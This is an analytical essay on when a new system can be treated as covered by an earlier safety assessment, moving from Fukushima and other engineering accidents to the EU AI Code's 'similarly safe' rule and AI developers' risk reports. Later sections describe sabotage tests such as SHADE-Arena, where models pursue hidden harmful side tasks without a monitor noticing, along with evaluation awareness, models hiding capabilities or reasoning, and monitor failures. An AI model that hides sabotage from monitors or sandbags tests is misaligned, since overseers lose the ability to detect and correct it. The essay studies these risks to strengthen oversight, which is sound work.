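The reference scenario for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was a tsunami. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the plant's original design in the 1960s allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The reasoning was that a plant able to survive a tsunami of that height could survive any that was likely to arrive.

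On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site, where the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above sea level. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators could still supply power afterwards. The water also reached switchgear and batteries in the basements, so operators at some reactors lost their instruments as well as their pumps, and three reactor cores melted.

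The generators backed each other up against mechanical faults, since one could run if another failed to start. But a single flood could disable most of them, because they stood in basements and needed seawater for cooling. Two air-cooled generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear had flooded. The generator that kept working, at the sixth reactor, was air-cooled and stood higher up, and it kept two reactors safe.

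Japanese guidelines contained the same mistake. They did not require designers to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because repair crews could be expected to fix the power lines or the emergency generators. This assumption is sensible for an ordinary breakdown, but a tsunami can destroy both the lines and the generators and block the roads that the crews would use.

At Fukushima Daiichi, a wave somewhat above the design height would mainly have threatened the seawater pumps on the shore, but one above 10 metres could reach the electrical equipment for four reactors, so harm did not grow steadily with wave height. The Onagawa plant, further north and closer to the earthquake's centre, faced a wave of about 13 metres, but it stood on ground that was nearly 15 metres high before the earthquake, and it shut down safely.

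TEPCO had good reason to doubt its reference wave. In 2002 a Japanese government body warned that a great tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including the stretch near the plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres over the site. Managers doubted the assumption behind the figure and, instead of building defences, asked a professional society to study it. Experts did disagree about that assumption, so the calculation could not be treated as a forecast.

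The power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi were all vulnerable to flooding, and this was less open to dispute than the likelihood of a 15-metre wave. The Japanese parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission reported in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power. A storm had also flooded safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France in 1999. So even people who thought a 15-metre wave very unlikely could have protected some batteries and switchgear from water.

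### Differences of degree and differences in kind

In each of these cases, something exceeded earlier experience on a scale engineers already used, and also differed from that experience in a way the scale couldn't measure.

| Accident | Change of degree | Change in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The coldest launch so far | Cold rubber failed to seal, which past erosion did not measure |
| Columbia | Foam 640 times as large as the test pieces | It hit a carbon panel instead of tiles |
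| Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity grew about five times as fast | One error shut down the main unit and its backup |
| 737 MAX | Stabiliser limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | The fault repeated itself and distracted the pilots |
| Fukushima | Wave more than twice the design height | Water disabled generators, switchgear and batteries together |

The Ariane 5 and Fukushima accidents mainly involved changes of degree that crossed a threshold. A smaller number or a lower wave would have done little harm, and the change in kind followed from the size. The 737 MAX accidents mainly involved a change in kind, because the false reading would have set off the same alarms and repeated commands even with the old limit of 0.6 degrees. Columbia involved both, since Crater couldn't have been used to assess the effect of even a much smaller piece of foam on the panels.

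Prevention looks more hopeful than the phrase "change in kind" suggests, because in all five cases comparing the new value with the largest one tested would have shown that the hazard lay outside earlier experience. That comparison takes almost no imagination. The questions for telling degree from kind take more, because they are about mechanisms and safeguards. The comparison wouldn't have revealed what was going to happen, but it would have been enough to reject the claim that the old analysis covered the hazard.

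### How often do comparisons fail?

We can't tell from five accidents how often bounding comparisons fail, because investigators rarely examine comparisons that haven't failed. Suppose regulators have accepted 1,000 comparisons. If 50 are wrong and each wrong one has a 2% chance of leading to an accident, we should expect one accident. If only ten are wrong and each has a 10% chance, we should also expect one. We couldn't distinguish the two cases from the accident reports, although five times as many comparisons are wrong in the first.

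Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. They find warnings in the files because they search for them, but the files of plants and aircraft that never had an accident presumably contain warnings too. So the finding that a failure was foreseeable is weaker than it sounds, except where the engineers themselves had recorded the mismatch between the new case and the analysed one, as they had for Columbia. The 737 MAX shows how easily a failed comparison can go unnoticed. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. If the airline had then repaired the sensor properly, the flight might have looked like evidence that pilots respond as Boeing assumed.

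Using records of events that did not end in disaster avoids part of this problem. Since 1979 the NRC has examined failures at American nuclear plants through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. For each failure, analysts calculate the chance that, given what went wrong, the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. For the corroded lid at Davis-Besse, analysts put the chance at about six in 1,000.

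An early study in this programme, published in 1982 by Minarick and Kukielka of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the events of 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage would occur between 1.7 and 4.5 times in 1,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400 had estimated roughly once in 20,000 reactor-years. Industry reviewers thought the new figure far too high, and it depended heavily on a few serious events, including Three Mile Island. Still, a gap of at least thirtyfold suggests that real plants were failing in ways that WASH-1400 had left out or underestimated.

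NRC staff reports from the mid-2000s checked recent accident precursors against each plant's own risk assessment. Most matched a combination of failures in the assessment, but roughly three in ten involved an initiating event or type of failure that it had not explicitly modelled. Specialists had studied these plants for decades, so lists of scenarios for newer technologies are unlikely to be more complete.

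The 30% figure measures how often the list was incomplete, not how often bounding comparisons failed. An event missing from the list can still be milder than one on it, and none of the precursors in those reports damaged a core. Comparisons can also fail for reasons other than an incomplete list.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have collected about 1,250 safety-related events from nuclear plants around the world. Sornette and Ayoub later drew on these near misses in their work on dragon kings. The collection is useful for studying how often several safeguards, or several reactors on one site, fail from a shared cause. But countries differ in how much they publish, and the researchers selected events for their importance to safety. The collection also lacks a count of the hazards that analysts examined and correctly dismissed, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

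Suokas and Pyy, of the Technical Research Centre of Finland, tested hazard analysis more directly in a 1988 report, *Evaluation of the Validity of Four Hazard Identification Methods with Event Descriptions*. They compared what four standard methods could find with descriptions of what had gone wrong in industrial plants. The hazard and operability study did best. In it, a team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature were too high or too low. But all four methods missed many of the factors that had contributed to the events. The study is old and small, and a method can miss one contributing factor without missing the accident, but the results do show that a competent team with a systematic method can overlook a good deal.

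No industry, including nuclear power, has a reliable estimate of how often bounding comparisons fail. This matters for the calculation by Ord and colleagues, in which the total risk depends on the chance that the safety argument is unsound. No record supports setting that chance at one in 10,000, and the few records that exist suggest that analysts miss scenarios far more often.

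## Rules for treating a new AI model as covered by an earlier assessment

AI developers compare new models with old ones far more often than reactor owners compare new hazards with old accidents, because a large developer may release a model about every two months. Proper testing is slow, and under European guidance at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of a serious risk. Developers therefore have good reason to use a continuity argument, the inference that a new model is probably safe in some respect because similar earlier models were.

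The European Union has a written rule on when developers may rely on an earlier assessment. It belongs to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The part containing the rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

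A company that signs the Code must assess a model fully before putting it on the market. It has to write scenarios for each serious risk, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Under Appendix 2, the company can skip part of this work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is normally one already assessed and judged acceptable.

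### What the European rule requires

A model can serve as a "safe reference model" if it meets three requirements:

- it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the European AI Office, which oversees the Code, has received the report; or it was on the market before the chapter was published;
- the developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
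- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models. They can also use another company's model for comparison, but the Code presumes they know enough about it only if they have everything they would need to assess it themselves, including its parameters (the numbers that training produces).

The new model must then pass three tests against the reference model:

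- **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- **Benchmarks.** On up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher on any of them, within a negligible margin of error.
- **Differences.** The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

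The developer applies these tests to one risk and one version of the model at a time. A new model might therefore be covered for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, and a pass for one version doesn't cover another with fewer safeguards.

If a model passes, its developer does not have to have independent outside experts evaluate it before release, or give such experts free access afterwards, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk identified, the developer does not have to update that report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. It must still look for risks, monitor the model in use and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

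Most of these exemptions remove outside scrutiny. The AI Office can still read the developer's justification, but that justification comes from the company that benefits from it. Boeing's comparison with a runaway stabiliser similarly excused Boeing from the analysis most likely to show that the comparison was wrong.

If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one that supports the comparison or to do all the work it had skipped.

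### Where the rule could let a false comparison through

The tests correspond fairly well to the conditions for a valid bounding comparison. The scenario test checks for new mechanisms of harm. The benchmark test concerns the demand on the safeguards against misuse, which can be greater for a more capable model, and the differences test covers the safeguards themselves.

The rules include no separate test of how steadily a model behaves. The benchmark test is based on the assumption that a less capable model is no more dangerous. This is plausible for advice on building weapons but doubtful for loss of control, where a model's tendencies matter as well as its abilities. A slightly weaker model that ignores its instructions more often would pass the benchmark test. The differences test could catch it, but only if the developer already knew about the behaviour or had reason to suspect it. A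 developer who investigates less will know of fewer differences, and a model that passes is exempt from outside evaluation, which might find more.

Two models with equal scores can also have different abilities. Touzet and colleagues point out that performance on one benchmark probably reflects several capabilities at once. Suppose a biology benchmark has 50 questions on planning experiments and 50 on fixing experiments that have failed. The reference model gets 45 planning questions and 15 fixing questions right, and the new model gets the reverse. Both score 60, but the new model is much more useful to a novice whose experiments keep failing. If both models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can't show which is more capable.

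The Code requires a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model, but gives no figure. It also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The margin applies to the benchmark and differences tests but not to the scenario test, where a change in kind should show up. It is hard to see how a margin could apply there, because a list of scenarios can't be adjusted by a percentage.

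The rule deals better with small increases that accumulate. A model that has skipped part of the full assessment apparently can't become a reference model, so developers have to compare each new model with one that was fully assessed. If they treated a 2% higher score as negligible, every covered model would score no more than 2% above a fully assessed one, however many they released.

The duty to use outside evaluators has an exception for similarly safe models, so a developer that used the exception could claim that its model still completed the full process. But the rule for models that lose their similarly safe status describes the skipped work as exempted "parts of the full" process, which supports the stricter reading that the process was not completed.

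The exception for older models is a bigger gap. A model marketed before the chapter came out can be a reference model without a full assessment if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. The exception doesn't require anyone to have looked for such grounds. An AI model could qualify after a week on the market, whereas European railway law requires a reference system to have a proven safety record.

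Developers needed a starting point for comparisons. The models of mid-2025 were already in wide use, and forbidding comparison with them while leaving them on sale would have been odd. The newest models are so much more capable that they would fail the benchmark test against any model of that period, so the exception matters mainly for smaller and cheaper ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into line with the AI Act, which should produce some of the missing assessments. Appendix 2 sets no date after which an unassessed model stops qualifying.

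### How it compares with the nuclear rule

The scenario test closely resembles the nuclear test for an accident "of a different type", one of the eight in 10 CFR 50.59.

| | Change to a nuclear plant | New AI model under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What must not be new | The type of accident | The risk scenario, if materially different |
| Which possibilities count | Credible accidents, about as likely as those in the safety report | Scenarios that the developer can reasonably foresee |
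| Reference | The plant's own safety report | A fully assessed model, or one marketed before the chapter came out |
| Increases in degree | Separate tests, with numerical guidelines for radiation dose | Benchmark scores, with no figure for the margin |
| Who makes the comparison | The plant's owner | The developer |
| If the comparison fails | The owner needs the NRC's approval | The developer completes the full assessment and decides for itself |

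The last row probably shows the most important difference. A nuclear owner who finds a new type of accident has to persuade a regulator before going ahead. An AI developer has to do more work and must not release the model if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, and sometimes up to 15 working days later.

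The comparison is also easier to make for a nuclear plant than for an AI model. A plant owner who adds a vent line to a pump can trace what the line affects. Training a new model can change any part of its behaviour, and developers find out what it can do largely by testing it afterwards, so they have no complete list of changes to check against the old scenarios.

The two fields also treat a failed reference differently. At Department of Energy sites, a contractor who finds that the safety analysis may be inadequate must first put the facility in a safe condition. Appendix 2 instead allows a developer six months, long enough to release perhaps three more models. Other parts of the Code limit the danger by requiring a developer who concludes that a model's own risk is unacceptable to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards before proceeding. But when a reference model fails, the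 developer often won't know whether the newer model's risk is acceptable, because it skipped that assessment.

### When developers reassess under their own policies

AI companies' policies mostly specify when a model needs a new analysis. If a new model doesn't meet those conditions, the company in effect treats it as covered by the earlier analysis.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research.

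The policy doesn't define "significantly". The October 2024 version used numbers, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. A judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a number, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Another weakness is that the trigger for public releases depends on capability alone. If Anthropic released a model that was no more capable than its predecessor but more inclined to deceive, this clause wouldn't require a separate risk analysis. The next regular report would cover the model, and Anthropic publishes test results for new releases in a document called a system card.

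Anthropic has also used a fixed point of comparison. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model whose capabilities clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it liked. Under the current policy, the point of comparison moves up whenever Anthropic publishes an analysis of a stronger model.

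The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the separate analyses a "diff" against the previous risk report, the programmer's word for a list of changes between two files. He objected that three to six months is a long interval when models come out every two months, and that nothing in version 3.0 stopped the company from releasing a model first. Listing changes is reasonable if the old report was thorough, but a risk that the old report missed won't appear among the changes.

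OpenAI compares each model with fixed levels of capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, provides for testing every model in its scope before deployment to see whether it may have reached a higher risk tier. The company treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing has changed, as a bounding comparison requires. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will also consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise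 the risk.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older internal policy, a model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. An earlier assessment had found only that it might. OpenAI changed its conclusion after gathering more evidence about the same model, so a reassessment trigger that responds only to new models would have missed the change.

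By then OpenAI was rewriting the policy, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. The company took a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a warning against relying on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) alone, and tightened its safeguards. Reviewing a model at each move makes sense even if the model hasn't changed, because the safeguards differ between stages. During research OpenAI relies heavily on isolation, but a model that employees or customers use for practical work needs more access, so the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour.

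Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also uses fixed levels, which it calls critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

### Comparison as part of a safety case

OpenAI wants to go further by requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

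Comparison is one of several kinds of argument such a case can contain. In their review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues also found arguments based on layers of safeguards, estimated risk, the causes of past failures, a system's inability to do harm, and compliance with standards. Only nine of the studies explicitly used a comparative argument.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways of comparing a new system with an earlier one. An analyst can measure both systems and show statistically that the new one is no worse on defined measures, or argue by analogy that the new system is safe because it resembles a safe one. An analogy is quicker and may be all that anyone has at first, but it weakens as the systems diverge. Appendix 2 uses measurement for the benchmark test and analogy for the other tests.

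The review found that many comparative claims relied on being "no worse than" a baseline without establishing whether the baseline had been shown to be safe, or how much worse would be too much. The EU Code's exception for older models has the first fault, and Anthropic's failure to define "significantly" is similar to the second.

For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues recommend combining comparison with other evidence. The developer shows that it followed a fixed procedure for making and reversing the update, that the new version is no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that measurements from actual use stay within limits set beforehand. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring after deployment. When an organisation builds on another company's model, the supplier may change the model without telling the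 organisation, so the system it assessed may no longer exist.

A worked example from Lee and colleagues shows how little a comparison can establish. A government had two people score each bid for a contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with an AI model. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured how much the two reviewers disagreed. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human and the AI 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new arrangement was at least as reliable as the old one.

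If those percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about three percentage points either way, so the AI arrangement could be twice as inconsistent as the old one. The acceptance limit of 5% was also well above the human figure. Two reviewers who share a bias will agree, so consistency is weak evidence that the scores are fair.

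### Marginal risk as a baseline

The contract example was a question of marginal risk, which Lee and colleagues write as a difference:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with the AI}} - R_{\text{without it}}$$

Appendix 2 normally compares a new model with one that somebody has judged acceptable, whereas a marginal-risk argument compares it with whatever already exists, whether or not that is acceptable.

The argument in favour is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If criminals can already download an equally capable model for free, withholding another one protects nobody. The EU Code applies this reasoning to theft by exempting a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This is sensible as long as the stolen model would be worse at everything a thief might want it for, but the exemption doesn't state this condition.

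Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concludes that it can't commit alone to everything it thinks the whole industry should do.

But every developer can reason this way at once. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% if attackers have no capable model and 5% if they have at least one. Five companies offer such models. Each can truthfully say that, given the other four, its own model adds no risk. The five marginal risks sum to zero, yet together the companies have raised the chance of an attack by four percentage points. Even the first company to release a model could have made the same argument by claiming that a rival was about to release something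 similar.

The calculation also depends on what attackers can use. A rival's model with strong safeguards gives them less help than an unprotected model of equal ability. A developer that compares only capabilities will therefore overstate the existing risk and understate what its own release adds.

Company policies allow marginal-risk arguments under certain conditions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. How strict that condition is depends on the baseline. If the rival's model counts as part of the existing risk, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards considerably before overall risk increased.

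Anthropic's policy has more procedure. If the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 also required the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if the decision rested partly on marginal risk. Version 3.4 requires their approval only if marginal risk "plays a major role".

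The policy also has commitments meant to stop competitors from lowering each other's safety standards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a marginal-risk argument is most tempting. Thezvi reads the policy as a decision to keep pace with rivals even when a release would be unsafe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

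Developers can stop the baseline from rising by fixing its date. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A developer can't make its model look safer against a fixed baseline by pointing to a rival's latest release. However, the result includes help that people could now get elsewhere, so it doesn't show what withholding the model would achieve. Anthropic's policy calls for information on both absolute and added risk, since the company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

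## What developers' risk reports show about comparison with earlier models

Anthropic has made the continuity argument in several reports since October 2025, each time about a more capable model. These reports mostly concern the danger that a model with access to the company's systems might undermine those systems, for example by distorting safety research or planting weaknesses in software for a later model to exploit. Anthropic first called this sabotage risk and now treats it under the broader heading of misalignment.

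### The first report and its use of an older model

Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 before it had any obligation to write such a report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the report as practice for obligations the company might have later. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible, because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably cover its tracks while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

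Experience with earlier models supported all three. The immediate predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was already very widely used, and Anthropic's staff and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of bad objectives in it. They had found no viable attempt at sabotage. Opus 4 differed from Sonnet 3.7 only moderately in design and scale, so Anthropic expected no dramatic change in what it could do or how it reasoned.

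Anthropic also used Sonnet 3.7 to run and score some of the tests of Opus 4, and it trusted those scores partly because Sonnet 3.7 had behaved well in use. By February 2026, Opus 4.5 and earlier models were doing the same for Opus 4.6. If every model in the family shared a hidden fault, an older model might miss it when scoring a newer one. This would be a common-cause failure, because the same fault would make both the old model's record and the new model's test results unreliable. Anthropic's main protection was that people had spent dozens of hours checking the scoring models' work.

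Opus 4 appeared less dangerous than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, in one version of an Anthropic test and more dangerous in another. In the test, SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and succeeds if it completes the side task without a monitoring model flagging it as suspicious. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11% of the time and Opus 4 never did, because it kept mentioning the side task. When the models could reason privately, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 16% of the time and Opus 4 26%. Anthropic thought all of these rates were low enough to support its conclusion, though it wasn't highly confident that it had drawn out the models' full ability.

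### Thirteen claims that a later model must not break

Anthropic wanted the report to cover later models too, as long as they were similar enough. It therefore listed 13 claims on which its conclusion depended, each with an example of something that would call it into doubt. Six of them concern the new model and the tests of it:

| Claim | Example of what would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited any new model that it will use widely | It puts a newly trained version into broad use without at least a partial repeat of the audit |
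| The audit can find dangerous goals in a model no more capable than Opus 4 | Researchers build a model that gets through the whole audit and could still commit sabotage |
| The tests can detect an ability to deceive the auditors | A new method more than halves the failure rate of Opus 4 on a sabotage test |
| The model has no new capabilities that undermine the audit | Its reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress, or much more of it takes place outside readable text |
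| The model is not much weaker than its training would suggest | Its abilities peak early in the final stage of training and then decline for no clear reason, which might mean it is hiding them |
| Progress is gradual | The model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model, or gains equivalent to five times the computation |

The other seven are that Anthropic knows of no further dangerous goals, that enough staff can see what the model does, that people still take part in critical safety work, that hidden flaws are hard to insert into the company's software, that the model is hard to steal, that no major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions, and that no rival developer uses it at scale.

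Such a list, like the toxicologists' list of excluded chemicals, makes it harder to excuse an inconvenient difference later. But by the time Anthropic finalised the report, it had already released all three models it judged against the list, so this was a weak test of whether the list would constrain the company.

The claim about gradual progress has a moving baseline. Anthropic measures the fivefold limit from the previous covered model, so after three successive models, each just under the limit, the third could use almost 125 times the computation of the starting model. The claim about reasoning has a fixed baseline, because Anthropic measures the three months of progress from Opus 4 itself. A series of small steps would eventually exceed three months of progress even if each step stayed within the fivefold limit. A fixed baseline is also the remedy for biocreep in drug trials.

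Anthropic found that its earlier risk analysis also covered Claude Opus 4.1. A lighter audit found no major new cause for concern, and the model showed no increase in ability on SHADE-Arena. For six of the 13 claims, Anthropic said only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. That is reasonable for a claim about governments' use of Claude, for example, since Opus 4.1 was only a moderate improvement. The claim about gradual progress is harder to check in the published version, because Anthropic redacted some details of how much the model had improved.

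Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not covered. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models recognised more often that they were being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap models, and the company did not cite Haiku 4.5's capabilities as a problem. A comparison based on capability alone could therefore have led Anthropic to cover Haiku 4.5, even though its evaluation awareness made the audit less trustworthy.

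This finding had little effect. Anthropic judged that the report would need at least minor revisions to cover the two models, but it had already released both, and its policy did not yet require such a report for them.

### METR's review of the scope

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the full text of Anthropic's report and some internal evidence before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, that Opus 4.1 fell within the report's scope, and that the risk would be low for any other model within that scope. METR had no significant objection to Anthropic's reasoning on scope, but its agreement about Opus 4.1 relied partly on the redacted material, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation separated the models.

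METR's objections were to the evidence about Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that the model would need to reason in writing to hide bad motives, and that people would see this reasoning. METR thought a model might recognise a test, or act on a bad goal, without writing anything down, particularly if training had discouraged it from revealing such thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that it had done only a negligible amount of this training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. The EU Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models to compare them, but Anthropic's first account of how it trained Opus 4 was unreliable.

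METR still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely, citing experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Because METR doubted the tests, this conclusion depended more on the argument from continuity with earlier models. An argument from not having seen incidents is only as strong as the search for them, so METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, advice that became important the following summer.

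### The argument loses weight in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four kinds of risk and used Opus 4.6 as the main example. Its continuity argument compared a new model with a previous one that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. The previous model's use also had to have produced no significant warning signs, even though people could see much of that use and were looking for trouble. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 met these requirements, but warned that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and couldn't show in advance that all its future models would be safe.

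The February report again had 13 claims, now with Opus 4.6 as the baseline. Anthropic dropped the claim about rival developers and added one about safeguards. A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena would cast doubt on the new claim. Moving the baseline was legitimate because Anthropic had assessed Opus 4.6 directly, rather than only finding that the report on Opus 4 covered it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about a separate report on Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but suggested more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's "very low" risk rating. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

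In April, Anthropic applied the continuity argument to Claude Mythos Preview, which was further ahead of Opus 4.6 in capability than earlier models had been of their predecessors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore gave the argument less weight than before. The company still relied on it to some extent because it thought the parts of development that matter most for alignment had changed less than capabilities had. It was also less confident in its researchers' finding that a subtly misaligned model was hard to produce by making small changes to normal training, because they had worked with much weaker models.

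The April report had no table of claims. Instead, Anthropic wrote that it would probably redo the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its assessment. This is safer if the company does so, because nobody can use a list to excuse a model from scrutiny. But it gives outsiders less to check than the fivefold limit did.

Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", while calling it the best-aligned model it had released. These judgements are compatible because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage each time if it is better at getting round obstacles and people trust it with more work. If a new model attempts something harmful half as often as the old one but is four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles, even though tests of the model's intentions show an improvement. A predecessor's good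 behaviour therefore doesn't put an upper limit on its successor's risk, even if the successor behaves better.

### Which ratings changed in August

Anthropic's second regular risk report appeared in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating applied to the current period and did not change the February rating for sabotage.

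Anthropic did retrospectively raise a different February rating, from "very low" to low. The summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies it as the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to novel ones. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models, and nobody had noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's admission that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

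The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also inferred an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sound even if this gap did no harm.

The error was in the reference analysis, so comparing models would not have exposed it. Even if Anthropic had correctly shown that a new model was no better at biology than the last one, the contractors would still have been using both without filters.

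The ratings are hard to compare over time because Anthropic gave no probabilities and changed what it was rating. In 2025 it said it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise estimate. The 2025 and February reports concerned actions that contribute to later catastrophes, while the April report referred to "significantly harmful outcomes" and included harm a model causes as a side effect. Part of the rise could come from wider definitions or more candid reporting. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

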